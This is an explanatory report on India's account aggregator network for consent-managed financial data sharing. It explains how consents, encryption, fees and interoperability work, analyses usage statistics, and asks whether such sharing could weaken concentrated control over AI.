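# Consent-managed data sharing and the concentration of AI capability

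## What is consent-managed data sharing, and why might it affect who controls AI?

In consent-managed data sharing, a person instructs an institution that holds records about them, most often a bank, to send those records to another firm they choose. A licensed intermediary, or consent manager, carries the permission between the two. The main example is India's account aggregator network, which opened in 2021. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, licenses companies called account aggregators to carry customers' financial data between institutions with the customers' consent, without reading or storing it. The institution that sends the records is the data provider, and the regulated institution that asks for them, typically a lender, is the data user. The permission is a consent artefact, a digitally signed, machine-readable record of what data may move, to whom, for what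 purpose and for how long. The IMF's *Data by People, for People* (2023) describes a design in which the intermediary knows who the parties are but cannot see the records, and the bank that sends them need not learn who wants them or why.

Such schemes began as a way to help people borrow, but some of their designers now also present them as a response to the concentration of control over AI. The Indian network grew out of the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), designed by iSPIRT, a volunteer technology think tank. In iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*, volunteer Raj Shekhar argues that a few laboratories, cloud companies and rich countries hold disproportionate control over AI, and that much of the problem is unequal access to data. If he is right, a system that lets data move out of the firms that hold it could change who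 builds AI and who profits from it.

### What a bank knows about its customer

Suppose a shop assistant's salary arrives in the same bank account every month, and she pays her rent, groceries and phone bill from it. Her bank can see how steady her income is, how close her balance gets to zero before payday and whether she pays the rent on time. If she applies for a loan elsewhere, the new lender sees only her application and whatever a credit bureau (a company that collects repayment records from many lenders) has on file. If she is a new-to-credit borrower, with no earlier loan on record, the bureau has nothing, so the lender has to turn her down, charge her more to cover the uncertainty or ask for paper statements. Her bank has an incumbent data advantage because it holds records that its rivals cannot see.

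The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, described the same thing among small businesses in 2016. According to its *Summary of final report retail banking investigation*, a firm's main bank knows more of the firm's financial history than other lenders do, so it can price credit more accurately and perhaps decide faster. Around 90% of small and medium-sized firms went to their main bank for overdrafts, ordinary business loans and credit cards, and more than half considered only one provider. The CMA attributed this partly to loyalty and the bother of applying elsewhere. The main bank's data advantage also discourages customers from switching, because a new bank without their old transactions might not offer the same overdraft.

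The information gap was one reason the CMA decided in 2016 to keep an older rule that stopped the big banks from making a business loan conditional on opening a current account. The CMA dropped the rule in December 2025. Its *Review of the SME Banking (Behavioural) Undertakings 2002* (2025) cites new competitors and changes in how customers behave, so the 2016 figures describe a market that has since changed.

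### Why firms keep to themselves what others could use

Economists call data nonrival because any number of firms can use it at once without using it up. A bank that let a rival read a customer's statements, for example, would still have the statements. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) builds a theory of data on this property. One of its examples is software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. If each hospital trains the software only on its own patients' images, every hospital gets a worse tool than it would if they all shared their images, and no hospital would lose any images by sharing.

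The simplest version of their model puts this in a line of algebra. Every unit a firm sells throws off one piece of data, and the data the firm has to work with is

D = [a·x + (1 − a)·s·N]·Y

where Y is the firm's output, N the number of firms, x the share of its own data that the firm may use, s the share of other firms' data that reaches it, and a the weight of its own data relative to theirs. The part that comes from other firms grows with N. The part that comes from the firm's own customers does not. So the more firms there are, the more they all lose when each one fences off its records and s falls towards zero.

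Firms withhold their data for an understandable reason: data that improves a rival's product may help the rival take the market. A hospital or bank that shares its data bears that risk, while most of the benefit goes to patients and borrowers elsewhere, and the price it could charge may not make up for this. Jones and Tonetti therefore consider giving the property right to consumers, who have no market to defend. In their model, consumers weigh the payment against their loss of privacy and sell their data widely.

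A loan applicant in India differs somewhat from the consumer in Jones and Tonetti's model, who sells data to every interested firm and gets paid. The applicant sends her records to a lender for a stated purpose and gets a decision on a loan. Jones and Tonetti also acknowledge that they leave out firms that use data to charge people different prices or turn some of them away, which are the main ways a lender uses a bank statement. Jones and Tonetti's argument is a good reason to think that hoarded data goes to waste, but a weaker reason to think that every borrower gains when data is shared.

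### Three remedies

Governments and engineers have developed three rather different ways to get data out of the firms that hold it, and people often treat them as the same.

Data portability is a person's ability to have data held by one firm sent to another. Consent-managed sharing is a form of data portability in which an intermediary handles the permission. Each request moves only the records of the customer who made it, so the recipient learns a great deal about that customer and nothing about anyone else. The total amount of data shared depends on how many people have a reason to ask.

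Bulk sharing happens because an authority orders it. Google has held more than 90% of the European search market for decades, and its record of what people type and click helps it improve its results, which strengthens its position. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must share that record under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms. Under the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), Google has to offer rival search engines its data on queries, rankings, clicks and views, for a price that covers the extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return. Nobody asks searchers for consent, so Google must first anonymise the data. It has to remove account names and internet addresses, drop queries that contain rare terms, and keep every user within a group of at least 1,000 people who share a location, a device type and a language.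 Companies whose AI chatbots offer search can also apply for the data, but they may use it only to improve search, not to train general-purpose AI models. Google challenged the order in court in late September and, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), also asked the judges to suspend it.

One remedy is pooling, in which several data holders let one calculation run over all their data for a common purpose. Credit bureaus are an old example. A newer one is a brain-tumour study led by Penn Medicine, in which 71 institutions trained a single model. iSPIRT says the study first required years of negotiating separate legal agreements and computer connections. It wants to make such projects routine through confidential clean rooms, which are hardware-protected computing environments where a model can train on data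 that nobody outside can read. The raw records stay under their holders' control.

These remedies affect an incumbent differently. Portability helps a rival win one customer at a time. Bulk sharing gives rivals a less precise view of patterns across all customers, which no single customer could provide. Pooling creates something new, such as a diagnostic model, and may leave each participant's own data as private as before. Whether "opening up data" would weaken dominant firms may therefore depend on which remedy is meant.

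### Where the Indian design came from

The Reserve Bank envisioned account aggregators in 2015, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. In September 2016 it issued the rules that created the licence. That same year, iSPIRT conceived DEPA, a general design for sharing any kind of personal data. Account aggregators became its first working form.

iSPIRT's *The best way forward for Privacy is to open up your data*, an early statement of the design, traces it back to the signed photocopies Indians used to hand over as proof of identity. These were copies of the card that carries their Aadhaar number, the national biometric identity. Nobody could keep track of the copies, and fraudsters reused some of them. The identity authority replaced the paper with a signed digital file that it sent straight to the bank or phone company once the holder agreed. iSPIRT's designers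 noticed that although the file was precise, people could still only say yes or no to sharing it. They responded with the consent artefact, which would let a person limit how long a firm could keep the data and whether it could pass the data on. It could even allow a lender to ask only whether income exceeds a certain figure and receive a yes or no.

Nandan Nilekani, who ran the Aadhaar programme until 2014, made the public case abroad. Indians "will be data rich before they become economically rich", Nilekani wrote in *Data to the People* (2018), and the data ought to help them close the gap. In August 2020 the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, published a discussion draft, *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020), and credited iSPIRT's team with preparing it. NITI Aayog reported that 92% of small businesses in India had no access to formal credit, and put the shortfall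 at 20 to 25 trillion rupees. Most lenders wanted collateral, but a shopkeeper who could easily send them tax filings and invoices might borrow against turnover instead.

NITI Aayog distinguished its aims from those of the UK's Open Banking scheme, which began as a competition measure. India's priorities were financial inclusion and individual control. Even so, NITI Aayog forecast that simple access to user data, or control of it, "will no longer be a source of competitive advantage", and that firms would have to win customers through better analysis. iSPIRT had already gone further, writing that opening up data removes its "monopoly value" altogether. But better analysis takes skilled staff and computing power, and large firms tend to have plenty of both, so these resources might matter more if access to data stops being an advantage.

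The draft says little about AI beyond the idea that people might contribute data to help improve machine-learning models. Nilekani had gone further in a July 2017 speech, excerpted in Governance Now's *India needs a data empowerment law* (2017). He said Google had moved from web search to maps, then to street photographs, and then, once machine learning was good enough to recognise objects on a road, to self-driving cars. He said a company with a massive pool of data could enter other markets very easily.

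### From a bank statement to an AI model

Economists who study the AI industry mostly agree that building a model takes three main inputs. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, name them as computing power, data and talent. Computing power, or "compute", mostly means specialised chips. Developers first train a model on a vast body of general material (pretraining), and may then adapt it with a smaller, usually labelled set of examples from one task (fine-tuning). Running a model means using the finished model on a new case. Training is a huge upfront cost, and in 2023 Vipra and Korinek described the cost of serving each additional user as very low by comparison. The company with the most users can therefore have the lowest training cost per user, which pushes the market for the most capable models towards a few large firms.

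Korinek and Vipra's later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), keeps the same three inputs and considers how concentration in this market could turn into an unprecedented accumulation of power as AI systems grow more capable. The policy brief *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) gives a reason the inputs matter so much. Every AI system optimises some measurable objective, and whoever controls the data, compute and expertise chooses that objective.

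Consent-managed sharing can let a company run a model on someone's data without training the model on it. When the shop assistant sends her statements to a lender, the lender runs a model on them to produce a score. The model learns from her records only if the lender keeps them, has the right to train on them, and collects enough others like them. iSPIRT also separates these uses. It describes account aggregators as built for one person sharing with one institution, and has designed a separate scheme, DEPA for AI Training, for collective use.

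So for a permission given on a phone to change who controls AI, four claims have to hold together:

1. Consent moves data in quantity.
2. The data that moves weakens the incumbents that used to hold it alone.
3. The data is of a kind that builds AI capability.
4. Data is a binding input to AI, meaning the one whose shortage limits output, so that more of the others would add little.

Every step in this chain has to hold, and success at one step is little evidence of success at the next. A network can connect a great many accounts but carry few requests, or carry many requests without weakening the big banks, because a big bank can be a data user as well. NITI Aayog intended this. Its principle of reciprocity obliges every institution that takes data to be ready to supply it, so the largest lender in the country can ask for the records of a small rival's customers on the same terms. Even if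 the big banks did lose ground, bank statements might teach a model a lot about who repays loans but very little about writing software or designing a drug. And if AI developers are limited by chips rather than data, freeing up data changes little at the top of the industry.

How strict the last two claims are depends on what "controlling AI" means. One market consists of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. A second, much larger market consists of businesses that adapt models to particular jobs such as lending, diagnosis or farm advice. Vipra and Korinek expected fierce competition there unless frontier developers extended their power into it. iSPIRT's case applies more to this second market, since it mostly concerns local adaptation and data held by hospitals, banks and universities. A small lender might well stop depending on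 its bigger rivals for records but still depend on a frontier developer for the model that processes them.

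## How does India's account aggregator network move data?

Suppose the shop assistant asks a non-bank lender, a company that lends without a full banking licence, for a personal loan, and the lender wants to see her bank statements. According to Business Standard's *Interoperability within AA network may reduce drop-offs at lender's end* (2026), borrowers in India have usually had to either upload PDF statements, which a dishonest applicant can doctor, or hand over their net-banking password so that software could log in and read the account. Some loan apps instead asked permission to read the borrower's text messages, since Indian banks text an alert for most transactions.

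A lender cannot be sure that a PDF bank statement is genuine. A borrower who shares her password opens her whole account to the lender until she changes it, and one who gives access to her messages exposes her private life along with her balance. The account aggregator network gives the lender a file that comes straight from the bank and covers a stated period, under a permission the borrower can cancel. How much data the network can move this way depends partly on how much she has to do before the file arrives.

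### From request to delivery

The lender first sends an aggregator a request specifying which records it wants, why, and for how long. The shop assistant then deals with the aggregator through its app or website, or through a component inside the lender's app. If she uses the component, she may hardly notice that a third company is involved in her loan.

The aggregator does not know which accounts she has, so it has to find them, a step called discovery. She names her bank, and the aggregator sends the bank her mobile number and either her tax number or her date of birth. Under the *Revised Circular to RBI regulated FIPs on Additional Identifiers for Discovery* (2026) from Sahamati, the network's industry body, a bank may report a match only when the two identifiers together point to a single customer, and it must then return all of that customer's accounts. Previously a mobile number could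 be enough, but families share phones and phone companies reissue old numbers, so a number alone can lead to someone else's account.

She then picks accounts and links them to her profile with the aggregator, typically by entering a one-time code from the bank. Linking establishes where a later request can go but doesn't move any records.

Next comes the consent artefact. Under the rules that the Reserve Bank of India (2025) now applies, it must contain:

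- the customer's identity
- the kind of information the lender wants
- the purpose
- the recipients
- an address that receives a notice each time someone uses the artefact
- the dates on which the consent begins and ends
- the aggregator's signature

That list does not include how often the lender may fetch records or how long it may keep them. ReBIT, the Reserve Bank's technology subsidiary, defines those fields in its technical standard, and Sahamati publishes "fair use" templates that cap them for each purpose. Sahamati's *Fair Use in the AA Ecosystem* (2024) contains the template for a lender that wants to keep monitoring a borrower's accounts after paying out the loan.

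| Field | Most that the monitoring template allows |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Code 104, monitoring of the accounts |
| Kinds of information | All types under the banking and securities regulators, plus sales-tax returns |
| Level of detail | Profile, summary and individual transactions |
| Frequency | 5 fetches a month |
| Period each fetch covers | 6 months |
| Expiry of the consent | End of the loan |
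| Data life (how long the lender may keep a fetch) | 1 month |

These limits are generous enough that the lender could fetch the shop assistant's transactions 180 times over a three-year loan. The one-month limit on data life starts to matter only when the loan ends, because until then the lender can collect a fresh six-month history every week. Sahamati also leaves it to the lender to start monitoring only after the loan is paid out and to fetch data only while the loan is active.

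When the customer approves the request, the aggregator verifies her identity with multi-factor authentication, then creates the consent artefact, signs it and sends it to her bank, according to Sahamati's *FAQ*. The bank checks the aggregator's credentials and the signature, which would reveal any tampering on the way, but it does not confirm the consent with her. Its only direct contact with her was earlier, when she linked the account. Sahamati calls this trust in the aggregator "a fundamental aspect of the AA architecture". It saves banks from having to confirm every consent with the borrower, but a careless or compromised aggregator could produce a consent that the customer never gave, and the bank could not tell this from the artefact.

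The bank must then confirm that the consent is valid and covers the requested dates and use, sign the records digitally and send them in real time. The signature solves the problem of doctored statements by letting the lender verify that the file came from the bank and that nobody has changed it since.

Later, the shop assistant can use the aggregator to withdraw all or part of her consent. The aggregator then sends the bank a new artefact with the updated terms. Withdrawal stops further fetches, but the lender keeps the data it has already fetched until its data life runs out, and then deletes it.

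### What "data-blind" covers

People in the industry call aggregators data-blind because encryption prevents them from reading the records they carry. The Reserve Bank's rules do not quite spell this out, but they bar an aggregator from keeping customers' financial information, asking for their passwords or using their data for anything except the service they requested.

For each data request, the lender's system creates a private key and a matching public key, and sends the public key to the bank through the aggregator. The bank's system creates its own pair. The bank combines its private key with the lender's public key to compute a secret number, and the lender computes the same number from its own private key and the bank's public key. The bank uses this number to encrypt the statement. The aggregator handles the encrypted file and both public keys, but it cannot feasibly work out the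 secret number from them.

This encryption protects the records from an aggregator that only looks at what it carries, but would not by itself stop one that swapped the lender's public key for its own. Protection therefore also depends on digital signatures, the threat of losing the licence, and an outside audit of the aggregator's systems at least once every two years.

Each party sees something different:

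| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | The terms of every consent, and who has received her data | What the lender does with it |
| Her bank | The records, who wants them and for what purpose | The lender's decision |
| Aggregator | Her identity, her linked accounts and every consent she gives | The contents of the records |
| Lender | The records, in readable form | Accounts she left out |

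An aggregator cannot read a customer's transactions, but it still knows a good deal about her. If she applies to four lenders in one week, it has a list of all four, with dates and purposes. The Reserve Bank requires it to show her such a list.

India's rules let the bank see who the lender is, whereas the IMF's design would hide this. The consent artefact names the recipient and the purpose, and the bank has to inspect it before sending any data. So the bank may learn that its customer is looking for a loan elsewhere, in time to make her an offer first. The Reserve Bank's Directions restrict what the aggregator and the lender may do with her records, but they include no matching rule about what the bank may do with this information. Other duties of confidentiality may apply to the bank, but it could use the information to sell her a loan without telling anyone.

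The lender decrypts the statement and feeds it into whatever model it uses to judge borrowers. The rules allow it to use or disclose the records only as the artefact specifies, but no hardware or encryption enforces this limit, as it would in a confidential clean room. If a lender broke the rules by keeping a copy, someone would have to detect it. Business Standard's *Account aggregator network gets a rate card; tech middlemen cut out* (2026) reports that many lenders also connect to the network through technology companies that are not directly regulated.

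### Who may take part

On 28 November 2025 the Reserve Bank replaced its 2016 Directions with the current ones, but existing approvals remain valid. An applicant must be a company with at least 20 million rupees of its own funds (a little over 200,000 US dollars) and debts of no more than seven times its own funds. It may not run any other business, or make payments or trades for its customers. These requirements are fairly light, and 17 companies have met them, according to the Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework*. The licence is separate from the role of consent manager under India's data protection law.

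Only an institution regulated by one of five authorities may request records as a data user: the Reserve Bank, the securities, insurance and pension regulators, and the finance ministry's revenue department. A technology company or an AI developer cannot join on its own account, even if its customers are willing. It can at most work for a bank, broker or insurer that is eligible, so the network does not give records directly to the companies that build AI models.

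The Reserve Bank also defines what counts as financial information. Its list of 19 entries includes bank deposits, shares, mutual funds, insurance policies, pension balances and sales-tax returns, but not loans or credit cards. The lender can see the shop assistant's income and spending but needs a credit bureau to learn what she owes and whether she pays on time, except where repayments show up in her bank account.

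This gap changes the effect of the reciprocity principle. The Reserve Bank requires an institution that it regulates and that joins as a data user to join as a data provider too, but only if it holds information on the list. A bank holds deposits, so it has to share its deposit records. A non-bank lender that only makes loans may hold nothing on the list. In that case the rule favours the non-bank lender, because it can read the bank's customer records while the bank cannot see the lender's loan records.

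The duty also does not cover institutions under the other regulators, although Sahamati urges them to follow the same principle. Eligible institutions can join the network, and the duty applies to those that join as users, so a bank that does not want anyone else's data has less reason to share its own.

### Who writes the detailed rules

The Reserve Bank's Directions contain little technical detail. For that, the Reserve Bank expects every institution it regulates to follow ReBIT's standard, which specifies how the computers of banks, aggregators and lenders communicate. ReBIT (2023) issued version 2.0.0 in August 2023, nearly four years after version 1.1. In April 2026 it added a standard for the customer's side of the process, with more than 100 requirements covering security, authentication and the consent screens. According to Sahamati's *ReBIT's AA Client Standards* (2026), this standard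 creates a common baseline whichever aggregator or lender the customer uses.

Sahamati, which began as an industry alliance, oversees conduct on the network. The Reserve Bank recognised it as the network's self-regulatory organisation on 5 June 2026. Sahamati had applied the year before, when the Reserve Bank invited applications, according to Informist's *Sahamati Foundation named self-regulatory organisation for acct aggregators* (2026). Its code of conduct, which Sahamati (2026) last revised in July, has separate parts for data users, aggregators and data providers.

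The fair-use templates are an example of self-regulation. Sahamati released the first library of them in May 2024. A year later, Sahamati (2025) asked lenders to adopt them by 15 May and reported that aggregators had agreed to begin checking requests on 1 June. Banks could act as a second check. A lender's request does not include the number of the template it follows, so the aggregator has to check the request's contents against the rules. A request that does not fit can be rejected. Sahamati's *Update to Fair Use Templates* (2026) changed the rules on how lenders word their purpose. Sahamati asked aggregators and banks not to reject requests over the new version alone until the lender was ready or until 12 March 2026, whichever came first.

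An automatic check like this can catch a lender that asks for ten years of transactions to approve a small loan, but not one that lies about its purpose, because the aggregator knows only the purpose the lender states. Sahamati's independence as rule-maker is also questionable, because its members include the institutions whose requests the templates restrict.

### Interoperability

Until late 2026 the shop assistant could complete every step correctly and still fail to send her statement, because each lender and each bank had to sign up with each aggregator separately. If her bank had not connected to the aggregator her lender used, the application stalled. If she already had a profile with a different aggregator, she had to register and link her accounts again, and many people gave up at that point.

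Venkatesh Krishnamoorti, head of the aggregator Saafe, told Business Standard that financial institutions usually connect to no more than four or five aggregators and that business has stayed concentrated among the top five. The network's designers meant it to reduce the dominance of large banks, but it has developed dominant firms of its own because each new connection involves legal and operational work.

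On 7 October 2026 the Reserve Bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, announced that aggregators would become interoperable, according to The New Indian Express' *RBI allows account aggregator interoperability* (2026). A customer registered with one aggregator will be able to use it for accounts and institutions connected through any of the others. The change will also let securities depositories add bank deposits to the consolidated investment statements they send investors. Malhotra suggested that this could help families find deposits they would otherwise overlook after the account holder's death.

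In late November, ReBIT moved the interoperability deadline from 31 December to 1 December, according to an email reviewed in Business Standard's *Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1* (2026). Based on Sahamati's *Advisories/Circulars*, the specifications appear to have come out only on 31 October, which left participants about a month. Sahamati's chief executive, B G Mahesh, said participants should have finished testing by the new date and should then go live. Nikhil Kurhe, who runs Finarkein, a company that works with the network, expected some of the larger banks to take longer, so their customers may not notice the change for a while.

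Interoperability makes it easier to run a small aggregator, because a newcomer no longer has to persuade each large bank to connect to it. But it also reduces privacy, because someone who uses a single aggregator for everything gives that company a complete list of her accounts and of the institutions that have asked about them. Moving that history to a rival could be difficult. Sahamati has said that customers should be able to download their consents from one aggregator and upload them to another, but according to its FAQ, the technical details still have to be worked out.

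### The fee

A price for the data itself came on the same day. Until then, banks had built and maintained the systems that send the data at their own expense, while lenders paid only the aggregators and technology companies in between. Sahamati's *Setting up a committee to chart a pricing mechanism for FIPs* (2023) explained that nearly free requests had helped the network get started but were straining banks' core computer systems. It took three years to agree on a remedy. Sahamati planned to introduce the fee on 1 November 2026, then postponed it by a month, citing the festival season and requests for delay, according to Business Standard's *Account aggregator network's new pricing model rollout postponed by a month* (2026).

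Since 1 December, according to Business Standard's *Account aggregator network moves to common economic model from Dec 1* (2026), a lender has paid a single consolidated fee to its aggregator. The aggregator keeps its share and passes the rest to the bank and Sahamati. Every data user gets the same published terms under one standard contract, which replaces separate bilateral deals. Nobody may charge customers directly for sharing data, although lenders can recover the cost through loan prices. For now, the fee schedule covers only deposits, including sole proprietors' current accounts. Sahamati is working on prices for other kinds of information.

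The unit of billing is one successful fetch from one account. A single application therefore costs the lender

cost = n × f

where n is the number of accounts it reads and f is the consolidated fee for one fetch. If the shop assistant shares a savings account and a fixed deposit, the lender pays 2f. If the bank's system fails to respond, it pays nothing for that attempt. But lenders also pay for applicants they turn down. A lender that approves one applicant in four, and reads two accounts for each, spends 8f on data for every loan it makes.

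Monitoring a three-year loan at the template's limit of five fetches a month would cost 180f per account, compared with f for the original application. A cost-conscious lender will probably fetch data much less often than the consent allows, so the fee might limit surveillance more than the template does.

The fee also adds to the incumbent's advantage. The shop assistant's own bank can read her account for free, while each rival has to pay for the same records, even for applicants it rejects. Large banks earn new income from providing data. The effect on competition depends on the size of f relative to the profit on a loan, and it will be greatest for the very small loans that first-time borrowers tend to want.

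On the other hand, free sharing gave banks little reason to do it well. A bank whose system often timed out lost nothing and kept its customers' records from rivals. Under the new terms, a bank earns its fee only if it meets a minimum success rate each month. Sahamati's October circular set that rate at 80% from 1 December, rising in later months. At 80%, a bank can fail to deliver one fetch in five and still get paid. A bank that misses the threshold loses only the fee, which it may be willing to give up to keep a good borrower.

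## How widely is the Indian network used, and by whom?

Consent can change who controls AI only if it moves data in large quantities, and by raw counts the Indian network does. The network opened on 2 September 2021. Business Standard reports that by 30 October 2026 it connected 177 data providers and 1,212 data users through 16 aggregators. Customers had given 620 million consents, and providers had delivered records more than 7 billion times.

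Almost every figure about the network comes from Sahamati, whose members run it. The Department of Financial Services publishes official counts but takes them from Sahamati's website. Sahamati also estimates how much lending the network supports. It gave the unabridged version of its FY25 report, *The Credit Reimagined*, only to the 12 lenders that had supplied the data. Divya Natarajan, writing for the Indian think tank IMPRI, complains that the public mostly gets running totals around anniversaries, which makes trends hard to follow. The totals also measure different things, and the largest are the least informative about use.

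### Enabled accounts and linked accounts

As of 31 March 2026, customers could share data from 2.88 billion accounts and had linked 284.6 million of them, fewer than one in ten. A bank enables an account by connecting its own systems to the network, and the customer, who may never hear about it, decides whether to link the account. Natarajan calls the gap between enabled and linked accounts arguably the network's most important unresolved problem.

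That comparison is a little harsh, since people have no reason to link an account until they want a loan or an app that needs it. But the enabled total also has gaps. By March 2025 all 12 public-sector banks and 14 of the 21 private banks supplied data, according to Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Ecosystem* (2025), but only 2 of about 1,500 urban cooperative banks did. For ordinary bank balances, the network covered only single-holder savings accounts and sole proprietors' current accounts, so a couple could not share statements from a joint account, and a shop registered as a company could not share its statements either.

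Nobody publishes a full series of linked-account numbers. The early figures below come from Natarajan and from CGAP's *Trust and Awareness Will Be Key for Open Finance Adoption in India* and *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India*. CGAP is a financial-inclusion research group based at the World Bank. The latest figure is from Free Press Journal's *RBI To Make Account Aggregators Interoperable, Allow CAS Bank Deposits*.

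| Date | Accounts linked (millions) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 1 | Natarajan |
| June 2023 | 9.4 | Natarajan |
| December 2023 | 39 | CGAP |
| March 2024 | 64 | CGAP |
| December 2024 | 120 | CGAP |
| September 2025 | 223 | Department of Financial Services |
| March 2026 | 285 | Department of Financial Services |
| August 2026 | 338 | Free Press Journal |

The number of linked accounts tripled in 2024, but since then customers have linked about 11 million a month, with little sign of acceleration. At that pace, it would take another eight years to link half of the accounts that banks and others had enabled by March 2026.

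Linked accounts are also not the same as users, though official statements sometimes confuse the two. In September 2025 the Department of Financial Services wrote that 223 million *users* had linked their accounts, but six months later it referred to *accounts* that users had linked. In the December 2025 issue of its newsletter, *Varta* (2026), Sahamati wrote that the network had "empowered" more than 240 million people. That figure is close to the number of linked accounts at the time, so it may be a count of accounts. Sahamati (2025) estimated in September 2025 that only 40 to 50 million people had obtained a loan, an insurance policy or another service through the network.

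### Consents, requests and data shares

Consents are a better guide to current activity than linked accounts, because a customer has to give one for each new request from a lender or app. Customers gave 7.7 million consents in April 2024 and 20.8 million in December 2025, according to *Credit Reimagined*, Sahamati's report on lending in the first half of FY26. In August 2026 they gave 27.9 million.

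The monthly series has one large break, in May 2025. The count for that month is 34.7 million consents, about twice that of April or June, because Sahamati added consents that one leading aggregator had not reported in earlier months. Growth rates calculated across that month are therefore too high. The correction of about 17 million consents also suggests that a single aggregator can carry a large share of the traffic.

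Many consents do not end in a loan. Customers gave roughly 110 million consents in the first half of FY26, setting aside the May correction. Institutions licensed to lend accounted for about 73% of consents in March 2025. If that share held, lenders collected around five consents for each of the 15 million loans that Sahamati estimates they made. Some people apply to several lenders, some are turned down, and a lender may need another consent to monitor a borrower after paying out the loan.

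Estimates of how many consent requests succeed differ widely. *Credit Reimagined* reports that the success rate has risen from 35–40% to 65–70%, and credits this improvement with bringing back lenders that had joined but become inactive. Yet in mid-2026 Sahamati (2026) counted 1.97 billion consent requests since launch and 493 million fulfilled consents, a rate of 25%. Rates between 35% and 70% cannot average 25%, so the two figures must measure different things. The higher one may leave out customers who abandon the process early, or the lower one may count every repeated attempt as a new request. On either measure, many requests fail, so lenders cannot yet rely on getting a customer's data.

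The figure of 7 billion data shares is the most impressive but probably the least useful. One consent can allow many fetches, and the total works out to about 11 deliveries per consent. The shares may also not have been counted the same way over time. In March 2025 Sahamati reported 180 million data-sharing transactions since launch, and by the end of the year it reported more than 5 billion data shares. Nine months at 425 million a month, the highest rate Sahamati gave for late 2025, would not account for the increase.

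Data shares have also moved in the opposite direction from consents. They fell from more than 425 million a month in late 2025 to 266 million in February 2026, then recovered to 352 million in August. In the January 2026 issue of its *Varta*, Sahamati attributed part of this fall to its fair-use rules, which it believes have made institutions more deliberate about when they fetch data. That is plausible, but one or two large apps refreshing customers' balances less often could have had the same effect.

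### How Sahamati estimates lending

Lending is the main use. Sahamati estimates that in FY26 lenders made 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees (about 40 billion US dollars) to borrowers who had shared data through the network. Those loans made up 8.4% of India's retail and small-business lending by value and 11.8% by number of loans, according to Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Powers ₹3.82 Lakh Crore in Credit* (2026). Their estimated value more than doubled from 1.67 trillion rupees in FY25.

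Nobody counts these loans directly. Twice a year Sahamati asks lenders how much they lent with the network's help, then scales up the answer on the assumption that the lenders who did not reply lend just as much per consent:

estimated lending = reported lending ÷ respondents' share of consents

The 16 lenders that replied for the first half of FY26 had 63.6% of lending consents and reported 9.6 million loans worth 934 billion rupees. Dividing that value by 0.636 gives an estimate of about 1.47 trillion rupees for all lenders. Sahamati compares this estimate with lending totals from CRIF High Mark, a credit bureau, to calculate a share of the whole market.

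Lending per consent varies a great deal between lenders. Banks made 3.6% of the loans in that half-year but supplied 27% of the money, which implies an average bank loan of about 720,000 rupees against 74,000 for everyone else. The estimate therefore depends on how many banks replied. If the 16 lenders that replied included every bank that used the network, the missing lenders were all non-banks with small loans, and the total should be nearer 1.37 trillion rupees. If the 16 included only half of the banks' consents, the total should be about 1.56 trillion. Either way, the estimate would be off by 6% or 7%, which is tolerable.

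Sahamati's estimate also depends on which of the largest lenders replied. The top five had 62.9% of consents in that half-year, almost exactly the share of all 16 respondents. If all five replied, the other 11 had less than 1% between them, and Sahamati is describing the whole market based almost entirely on five companies. If one of the five did not reply, which seems more likely, the method replaces a very large lender with an average of the others, and nobody outside Sahamati can tell whether that makes the total too high or too low.

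The estimate may also be too high, because lenders that get a lot of business through the network are more willing to report it, while the hundreds that have barely integrated it probably make fewer loans per consent. Even an accurate total would include loans that would have gone ahead with a PDF statement, so it would measure how often lenders use the network but be weak evidence of how much extra credit exists because of it.

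The published totals also mix scaled and unscaled figures. *Credit Reimagined* gives 2.44 trillion rupees as the total lent from the launch to September 2025, which is less than the 3.14 trillion estimated for FY25 and the first half of FY26 alone, because the smaller number is the unscaled sum of what lenders reported. Sahamati's finding that lending rose by 99.85% between the first halves of FY25 and FY26 also compares unscaled survey figures, so some of the rise could come from more lenders replying.

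### Non-bank lenders, then banks

The early users were mostly non-bank lenders, which accounted for 92.7% of lenders' use of the network in the first half of FY26, against 4.8% for private banks and 1% for public-sector banks. This is unsurprising, since non-bank lenders usually have no depositors of their own.

Banks supplied 47.3% of lending through the network by value in the second half of FY26, up from 27% in the first half. If Sahamati's figure for the year is the sum of its two half-year estimates, total lending rose from 1.47 to 2.35 trillion rupees between the two halves. Lending by banks would then have nearly tripled, accounting for about four fifths of the increase.

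Some of that may come from the survey method. Banks make large loans on relatively few consents, so if one big bank replied for the first time, reported lending would rise a lot while the share of consents that Sahamati divides by would barely change. The method would then scale up that bank's loans along with everyone else's. Banks have clearly become serious users, but it is less certain how quickly this happened.

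Use is also concentrated among a few lenders, though less than it was:

| Share of lending consents | Apr–Sep 2024 | Oct 2024–Mar 2025 | Apr–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 lenders | 71.6% | 69.2% | 62.9% |
| Top 10 lenders | 82.8% | 81.7% | 74.4% |
| Top 20 lenders | 92.0% | 91.1% | 86.6% |

Lenders outside the top 20 raised their share from 8% to 13.4% in a year, but hundreds of lenders split that share, so the typical institution on the list of 1,212 data users still hardly uses the network. In March 2025, only 318 of more than 9,000 non-bank lenders and similar companies had joined.

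The head of Saafe says the top five aggregators have most of the business, but Sahamati doesn't publish shares by company. At the end of 2025, only 90 of the 176 providers worked with four or more aggregators. Interoperability should make these limited connections matter less.

### Small loans and bank statements

Lenders mostly use the network for small loans without collateral. Among the 14 lenders that gave a breakdown for the first half of FY26, personal loans made up 48.7% of loan value, loans for consumer goods such as household appliances made up 25.1%, and unsecured business loans made up 10.8%. The average loan was about 97,000 rupees (roughly 1,000 dollars).

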